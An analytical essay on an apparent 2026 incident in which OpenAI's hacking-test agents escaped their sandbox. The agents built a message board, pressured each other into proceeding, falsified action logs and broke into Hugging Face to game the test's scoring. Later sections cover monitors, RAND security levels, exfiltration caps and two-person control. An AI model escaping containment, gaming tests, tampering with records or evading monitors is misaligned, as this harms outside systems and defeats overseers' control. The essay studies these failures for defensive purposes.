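
### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

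The trouble began with broken tasks. During a training run on 12 May, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

Around that time, an internal team noticed both forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not explained how the team responded.

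On 27 June the security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but the staff probably saw the alert as an expected result of a hacking test.

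The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. This side effect exposed activity that the safeguards had not stopped, much as slow logins had exposed the XZ back door. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights. Their response would have been a good one for an ordinary break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about, stopped giving new workloads the shared login, built a fresh copy of the server, and told the manufacturer.

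But according to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders at the same company had identified it eight days earlier. Google had the same problem with Linwei Ding, because information about his uploads, badge scans and interview went to different people.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, with the rebuilt server as the permitted route. Agents were on the internet again soon after midnight UTC, and they had a new message board by that evening.

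Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an unknown AI system had broken into it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled the logins because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attack had come from its own test.

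The restart on 7 July looks like the worst of these decisions. On-call staff gave the 27 June advice quickly, on a Saturday, about activity that could pass for part of the test. By 7 July OpenAI had proof that agents had taken over the server meant to contain them. It repaired the known flaws, which makes sense if the problem is a faulty product, but the agents had found more than one flaw in that product in about six weeks and were likely to find more.

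Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its staff received in those weeks or how many similar ones came to nothing. If there were hundreds, the 27 June decision is easier to forgive, but not how staff handled the 5 July discovery, because a takeover by the agents under test can hardly have been routine.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

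Many of the unsolved tasks are probably unsolvable. Each task asks the agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program, and it is hard to know beforehand whether that flaw can be exploited. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the 22% of tasks left unsolved, presumably because models sometimes solved tasks another way.

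An impossible task needn't cause harm if the agent gives up, but these agents rarely did. OpenAI had trained the internal research model, which did most of the work, to be highly persistent. For this test, OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents with more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI first said that they broke in to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, two days before the break-in. The agents had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating.

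OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make this check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. Hundreds of them had acted on one false belief, much as every official at the English banks had dismissed complaints for the same wrong reason.

Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told the agents to use only the named flaw. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it prohibited attacks on third parties.

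### What the message board changed

Tens of thousands of agents took part in the restarted tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Communication on this scale weakens layered defence more than it might seem. Suppose there are three layers, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past any one of them. An agent working alone has to get past all three, so its chance is one in a billion. Even with 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one gets through is about one in 830,000.

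Now let the agents share what they find. Each layer has to fall only once, to any of the 1,200, and then it is open to all of them. The chance that all three layers fall becomes

(1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.34

or about 34%. The layers are as strong as before and still independent. The numbers are invented, and real agents can't always use each other's discoveries, but the gap is so large that the conclusion survives a good deal of adjustment. Keeping the agents apart was a layer in its own right, and probably the most valuable one OpenAI had. This is why it mattered so much that the leaders of the 5 July response overlooked the messages. They fixed a hole in the server and missed the loss of a layer that had been protecting all the others.

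In July the agents got past security controls one at a time and wrote down how, although OpenAI argues that when controls are independent, a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used key material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Discoveries can remain useful after the agents that made them have stopped running, just as data stolen from Mercor later helped strangers find Claude Mythos Preview.

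Agents could also persuade each other through the board. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. This was social engineering between agents, and it used a deadline, as scam emails to accounts departments often do.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model, so an argument that persuaded one would probably persuade others. A few agents refused to take part at all. One proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access met the objection that this would be social engineering of a real person, even though the agents were already using strangers' logins by then.

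### The break-in, and what worked at Hugging Face

To attack Hugging Face from inside, the agents needed access to accounts there. They tried to open some, and OpenAI says it has seen no sign that they succeeded. They didn't need new accounts, though, because on 10 July an agent found 14 working login tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. A login token is a string of characters that lets a program use someone's account. Their owners had left them exposed, presumably by accident, and all 14 allowed uploads.

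Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that people upload, and flaws in the processing software let the agents take control of a server by uploading a malicious dataset. Permission to upload a dataset should not give an intruder that much access. The users' carelessness gave the agents a way to upload it, but the software flaws were the bigger problem, since a patient person could have opened an account honestly and done the same.

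A large site also can't count on every user to keep their tokens secret. If one user in 100,000 leaves a working token in public, a site with a million users has about ten exposed tokens. Hugging Face could search its public datasets for exposed tokens and cancel them, but the agent seems to have had to piece these together, so a simple search might have missed them.

Once inside, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

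Hugging Face deserves credit for catching the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used a language model to sort its security signals, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, and told the public three days later without knowing who the attacker was. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Some internal defenses also worked. One agent took over a server and tried to use the server's credentials to read secrets elsewhere, but the credentials didn't allow it. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change was never put into use.

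Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because it sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, whose misuse filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from somebody planning one, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. Other companies' filters had therefore delayed the response to an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out with their own filters off. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

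Two facts make Hugging Face's success slightly less impressive. The break-in happened over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that alerts had taken longer to reach someone before. The attack had also mostly subsided by the time Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was.

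Still, Hugging Face detected the intruder within days, though it had no particular reason to expect one. OpenAI was running the intruder on its own computers but, according to KQED, didn't connect it to the attack until days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

### New capabilities or missed warnings

OpenAI's first explanation emphasized how capable its models had become. In July it called the incident "unprecedented" and said the main lesson was that safety has to keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities. The technical report adds that the incident required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

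The agents' new capabilities explain a lot. The agents found flaws that the software's makers had missed and combined them quickly, so a company that had tested its sandbox in 2025 might reasonably have thought it secure. But new capabilities best explain the first escape, in May, and are a poor explanation for July, when OpenAI already knew what its agents could do to that server. The "confluence" wasn't very rare either, because impossible tasks and messages between agents had also occurred together in May.

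Outside critics focused on OpenAI's response. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, one of the security firm's experts, points out that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package server but didn't add monitoring that would catch them doing it again. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence", which is harsh, but OpenAI's own timeline supports the criticism. OpenAI seems undecided about how much to concede. Its technical report says early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should" have.

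California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety and says this was "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

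These are allegations, and the count of 80 incidents means little without a definition of an incident. The state has a decent case that the break-in was foreseeable. By July, OpenAI could have foreseen that the agents would get out again. It was less obvious that they would attack another company, but OpenAI's investigation found that on 26 May agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face. If anyone at OpenAI knew about that before July, the break-in was foreseeable in some detail. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone knew.

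Other labs have the same problem. That isn't much of a defence, but it does suggest that suing one company won't solve it. European law may not help much either, because its duty to report serious incidents applies only to models that a company has put on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

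In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's findings about its training support her concern about motives. Some agents were rewarded for getting past the limits of their training tasks, for example by copying a program they were supposed to recreate, and such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

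Training that discourages break-ins reduces how many agents try, and better controls reduce how many of those agents succeed. Restarting the tests on 7 July would have been unjustified even with better training or controls.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that four safeguards it uses elsewhere would have detected the attack. The evidence for them varies a lot.

The misuse filters would almost certainly have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think they would also have blocked many of the agents' actions. But ExploitGym consists of hacking, so the filters would have flagged legitimate attempts too, and turning them on would have prevented the attack mainly by stopping the test itself.

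OpenAI also gives its commercial products standing instructions to stay within bounds. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by up to a factor of 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. If that drop had applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have taken part. That would be a large improvement for very little money. But OpenAI calls some of this work preliminary, and the agents in July had already ignored an instruction to use only the named flaw. The drop might also be smaller for an agent that has just heard from hundreds of others that the attack is going well.

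The third safeguard is automatic review by a second model. OpenAI ran it on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That would be enough to raise an alarm, but not nearly enough to contain an agent that keeps trying. OpenAI doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which would matter in a test where thousands of agents are supposed to be hacking.

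OpenAI's strongest claim is that the current version of its monitors, the programs that read models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable, because the agents wrote about their plans quite openly. However, OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident and then tested them on the same incident, so they should be expected to do well. The result shows that the monitors can recognise this attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would recognise the next one.

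Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use other logs, but Wijk and colleagues believed they had the real ones. All the tampering they found was small and experimental, and the agents made no effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would therefore probably have detected the tampering, but one that reads only their actions might eventually have been fooled.

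OpenAI is probably right that its other safeguards would have detected the attack, but it is much less clear that detection would have stopped it. When the security tool detected the agents on 27 June, a person let the test continue. Another alarm on 9 or 10 July would have come just after OpenAI's leaders had dealt with the server, when they believed the problem was solved.

### Independent controls and a new default

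In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", and that nobody should assume any single one is fully robust. Security engineers have given this advice for decades, and OpenAI's plan puts some of it into practice. High-risk agents will now run behind two separate sets of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines. After the attack was discovered, OpenAI also removed the package server from the research environment, which it could have done on 5 July if it had accepted slower research.

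Monitoring is harder to make independent, because the monitors run in the same company as the agents they watch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. There is no sign that they used those credentials to stop it from detecting them. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can switch off its monitor, the sandbox and the monitor can fail together, however different they look. The monitor's controls have to be out of reach of every agent, even one that has taken over the surrounding machines.

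OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously. This is useful because a tester similar to the intruder will tend to find the same weaknesses. In a monitor, however, that similarity is a drawback. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when it analysed the transcripts for them, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI would benefit from using its own models for the attacks and another developer's models for some of the monitoring.

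The most promising change is that staff are now expected to pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the test, which they let run because they found no good reason to stop it.

On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents were reading OpenAI's secrets, and responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. With a 30-minute limit, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents got to the secrets, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe.

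People still make that classification and decide whether an alert is false. Stopping a large test wastes expensive computing time and annoys the researchers waiting for it. If most severe alerts turn out to be harmless, staff may learn to clear them quickly, as programmers learn to click through approval prompts. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, but this won't help when someone answers at once and wrongly says that everything is fine.

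## RAND's security levels for AI model weights and research secrets

RAND has tried to work out in advance which safeguards an AI company needs against which attackers, whereas OpenAI changed its rules after its agents had broken into another company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five levels of protection for weights, and a July 2026 RAND report extended them to research secrets. Both reports cover bribery and burglary as well as software flaws, so they illustrate how human and machine safeguards can support each other.

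### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including staff of AI companies and government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting out-of-date software or using stolen passwords. Others involve eavesdropping, breaking into a building or tampering with a supplier's product. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real systems of some kind.

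Five of the 38 attack vectors work mainly through people. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, place an agent in a job at the company, gain financial or legal leverage over the company, or get its leaders to grant access. RAND thinks such approaches are easier than most people assume, because recruiters don't have to admit who they are. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive may believe they are helping to make it more open. A spy agency can also train agents before choosing a target, because many companies hire on similar criteria.

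RAND warns that spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another. An intruder has to get past every layer on a route but needs only one route. If a company cut the chance of success on each of the 38 routes to 1%, and the routes were independent, an attacker who tried them all would still have about a 32% chance of succeeding on at least one (1 − 0.99³⁸).

The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to five classes of attacker:

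| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Independent layers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | No number set |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | No number set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 |
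| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | 8 |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates, which have far more money, because the two cost about the same to defend against. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND calls a security layer independent if it should hold even when every other layer has completely failed.

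The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The requirement for two, four and eight layers is therefore based on informed judgement rather than experiments.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. However, the thief needs chips, data and engineers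 to use the technique.

The new list has 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are new: watching or listening from outside a building, hiding recording devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. The first five don't require breaking into a computer.

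Insights are harder to guard than weights mainly because they are so much smaller. Two pages of notes take up about 5 kilobytes, so a 2-terabyte file of weights is 400 million times larger. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A researcher who moves to a competitor takes insights along and may not know which ones are secret.

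The main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second insight security level (ISL2), managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal lists of who may see what, ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, and ISL5 limits people in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment each. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may undermine these arrangements by showing an employee material from a compartment the employee isn't allowed to open.

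Some attack routes seemed feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering and former employees. These attacks work mostly because of the defender's mistakes, so even a company worried about foreign spies should fix those mistakes first.

### What companies say they have reached

Neither RAND report gives a level to a named company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, which mostly extend ordinary good practice. That may be optimistic, since Linwei Ding's lawyers said that many people at Google could open the documents he took. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the highest level for model weights.

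Companies' statements are hard to convert into these levels. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups that specifically target the company from the threats those protections covered. SL3 is supposed to stop even a senior member of the research team, so Anthropic was apparently claiming somewhat less than SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, but this doesn't show that the company has reached those levels. A company may also reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its research secrets, so a single level for the whole company would mean little.

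### A cap on data leaving the store

Model weights are large files that take time to move, which helps the defender. A company can slow the transfer further by limiting how fast data leaves the place where it stores the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them at 125 megabytes a second takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could start in the evening and finish before anyone came to work. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes about 23 days.

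RAND suggests much tighter limits on how much data can leave. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns only 400 kilobytes of results an hour. At SL4, hardware such as a cable with limited capacity restricts total output to about 5% of the weights' size a year. At SL5, the main store has no connection to the outside world, and at most 50 gigabytes a month may leave it. Several people must approve each transfer first.

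A thief may not need the whole file. A compressed copy that keeps only four bits of each number can work decently, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. That makes a big difference to how long a theft takes:

| Limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
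|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 100 gigabytes a year (SL4, 5% of 2 terabytes) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3 option) | 570 years | 57 years |

The SL5 limit allows more data out than the SL4 limit because it relies on people to check everything that leaves. None of these limits protects insights, because even at 400 kilobytes an hour, two pages of notes would take only 45 seconds to get out.

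The experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The sceptics have a point about commercial products. At 4 bytes per token (a word or word fragment), 100 gigabytes a year is about 800 tokens a second, enough to serve 16 customers at 50 tokens a second each. A company with millions of customers would need a huge number of stores, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. An intruder who got into 100 of them could take a different 1% of the weights from each and have the whole model in 73 days. For products, RAND prefers special hardware that can run a model but cannot output its weights, though it knew of no existing example. A cap is much better suited to a research store, which has fewer users who need less data.

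Someone still has to notice the slow copy. Suppose a daily check has a 10% chance of spotting it. Over 23 days, the chance that at least one check spots it is 1 − 0.9²³, or about 91%. A copy that takes 4.4 hours faces at most one check, so the chance is 10% at best. The cap helps by allowing 23 checks instead of one, but the 91% figure holds only if the checks are independent. If the monitoring program misclassifies the theft as a routine backup one day, it will probably do so every day.

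### Who can lift the cap

Engineers sometimes have a good reason to move a whole model, for example to a new data centre, so somebody has to be able to lift the cap. If one administrator can lift it alone, an attacker who bribes, threatens or deceives that administrator, or steals their login, can again copy the model in 4.4 hours, however low the company sets the cap.

Having many such administrators makes this worse. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, imagines a company that gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. Nevo also doubts that any chief executive knows 50 employees well enough to be that sure of them.

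The same calculation applies to 50 people who can each lift the cap. With two-person control, a thief among them needs an accomplice. The chance that at least two of the 50 are untrustworthy is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹) ≈ 0.26

or 26%. This is still high, because it assumes that any two thieves will find each other and work together. If the system picks the second approver at random, a thief has only a 2% chance of getting another thief. Even if every thief in the group makes one attempt, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2%. An honest approver will also see most of the attempts and can report them.

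Reducing the number of people with access also lowers the risk of a leak. At SL3, RAND would let only 20 people make copies of the weights. With 20 people instead of 50, the chance of a leak falls from 64% to 33% if one person can act alone, from 26% to 6% if any two can act together, and from 2% to 0.8% if the system picks the approver. Some of the experts thought a company could not secure its weights without cutting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

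These figures assume that the two people fail independently. But an intruder who controls both their computers needs no accomplice, and a shared display can mislead both people, as at Bybit. RAND's SL4 addresses this well in two ways. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The cap is in the hardware, so lifting it requires entering a guarded area that even two people together can't enter without further approval.

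The cap also makes approvers less likely to approve requests out of habit, the way many users of coding agents do. Ordinary research fits under the cap, so approvers see only a few unusual requests.

### When more guards mean less security

Even if two approvers are better than one, adding a third, or another team of guards, may not improve security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argues that adding guards can reduce security, for three reasons.

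Guards can themselves be a common cause of failure, since any new guard could be an insider. Suppose each guard halves an outsider's chance of getting in but has a 0.5% chance of betraying the site, and one traitor is enough to breach it. With five guards, the outsider's chance is 3.1% and the chance of a traitor is 2.5%, for a total of 5.6%. The total is lowest with seven guards, at about 4.2%. With 20 guards, almost no outsider gets in, but the chance of a traitor is 9.5%, so the site is less safe than with five.

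Two-person control largely solves this problem. If a betrayal needs two guards instead of one, the chance that a group of 20 guards includes enough traitors falls from 9.5% to about 0.4%.

Sagan's second reason is that people leave work to others. This seriously threatens two-person control, because each approver may assume the other has checked. Suppose one approver working alone misses 10% of bad requests, but each of two approvers relaxes and misses 35%. Even if their failures are independent, together they miss 0.35², or about 12%, so adding the second approver makes the company slightly less safe.

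The third is that people take greater risks because they feel protected. A company with a strict cap might give more people access to the weights, or put off fixing its monitoring.

### The break-in at Y-12

A break-in eight years later was a partial test of these ideas. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for the American government. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on the outer wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with hammers.

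The Department of Energy's inspector general found failures in almost every layer of security. An important camera had been broken for about six months. The alarm system gave frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work. Managers had relied on patrols and other stopgaps instead of quickly repairing the equipment.

All three of Sagan's mechanisms may have been at work. False alarms can make many guards fail for the same reason, because they can teach the whole force to doubt its equipment. The guards who heard the hammering may have left it to someone else to investigate, though they may simply have been mistaken about what it was. Managers can more easily tolerate a broken camera when they have patrols, and a patrol may relax if it believes the cameras work.

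The Y-12 break-in is good evidence that an expensive set of layers can fail together, but weak evidence that adding guards causes such failures. With half as many guards and the same broken camera, the plant might have done worse. The activists also never got inside the building, so they did not test its innermost defences.

Bunn had made a similar reply to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In his view, Sagan's arguments prove that a plant should think carefully about the size of its guard force, but they don't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, a limit Sagan himself acknowledged. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong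 it is at a real plant. The designer Don Norman was more sympathetic to Sagan and wrote in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that many attempts to improve security weaken it.

RAND's levels are open to the same objection, since they call for up to eight layers and, at SL4, a security team of about 100 people. But they also include some good answers to it, such as reducing the number of people with access and having software enforce rules where it can. RAND would also have a company treat the failure of any one layer in a test as a failure of the whole system. Under that rule, Y-12's managers could not have used the patrols to excuse the broken camera.

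### Slower and more secretive research

Strong security is expensive, and much of the burden falls on research. Even at SL3, researchers could no longer read or copy the weights freely. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow. SL3 could therefore slow safety research unless somebody builds new tools. At SL4 the security team can veto product decisions, and at SL5 staff may not break a security rule even to restore a failed system.

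Protecting insights intrudes more on people's lives than protecting weights does, because researchers carry the secrets with them. At ISL4, staff need approval for foreign travel, the company reviews their papers and blog posts, and those with the most sensitive access have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At ISL5, they can work only on secure premises and might have to live there or nearby. Access to some insights might also require a security clearance from a single country, which would exclude many capable researchers. The experts mostly agreed that such measures are effective and burdensome, but disagreed about whether they are worth it.

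Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to companies to decide which insights to protect. Strict secrecy makes more sense for a technique that competitors would need years to discover than for one they will find in a few weeks. Keeping a technique secret also prevents outsiders from checking it, improving it and using it for good purposes.

Compartments can also make a company worse at noticing trouble. At both Google and OpenAI, different people had warnings that nobody put together. Strict compartments would make such failures more likely, unless some investigators can see across all of them. A thief would most like to recruit those investigators, so they need two-person control more than anyone else.

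Keeping staff informed is worthwhile because they often see the first signs that a colleague is taking information. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of this, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. If a company makes its staff resent the security team, they may report such behaviour less often.

### Defences that only cost an attacker time

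Many safeguards make an attack so tedious that most attackers give up, though it remains possible. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic judged that such defences may become considerably weaker against attackers who use AI, because models can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. It expected hard barriers to remain valuable. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the British government's tests point the same way. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

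Suppose an attack needs 1,000 hours of dull work that many workers can share. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 25 weeks and might well give up. A hundred AI agents working at a person's speed would finish in 10 hours.

A cap on outgoing data is different because agents can't add bandwidth. A hundred agents sharing a 1-megabyte-a-second connection still need 23 days to copy 2 terabytes. They can easily wait that long, so a cap at that speed protects the weights only if somebody notices the copying in time. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the copy would take 570 years, which makes the cap a hard barrier as long as nobody lifts it.

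That makes the people who can lift the cap a more attractive target, and repeated requests can eventually get past them. If an approver wrongly accepts 1% of bad requests, an agent that can send 100 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Two-person control lowers this to about 1% if the approvers make mistakes independently, but the chance rises again if the agent keeps sending requests. The company should therefore treat a refused request to lift the cap as a possible attack and investigate it before allowing another.

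RAND's classes of attacker need revising for the same reason. RAND classifies operations by their people, time and money, but a lone criminal with $10,000 and a good model may now manage some of what used to take ten professionals. If so, a company at SL2 may no longer be safe from the attackers that SL2 is supposed to stop.
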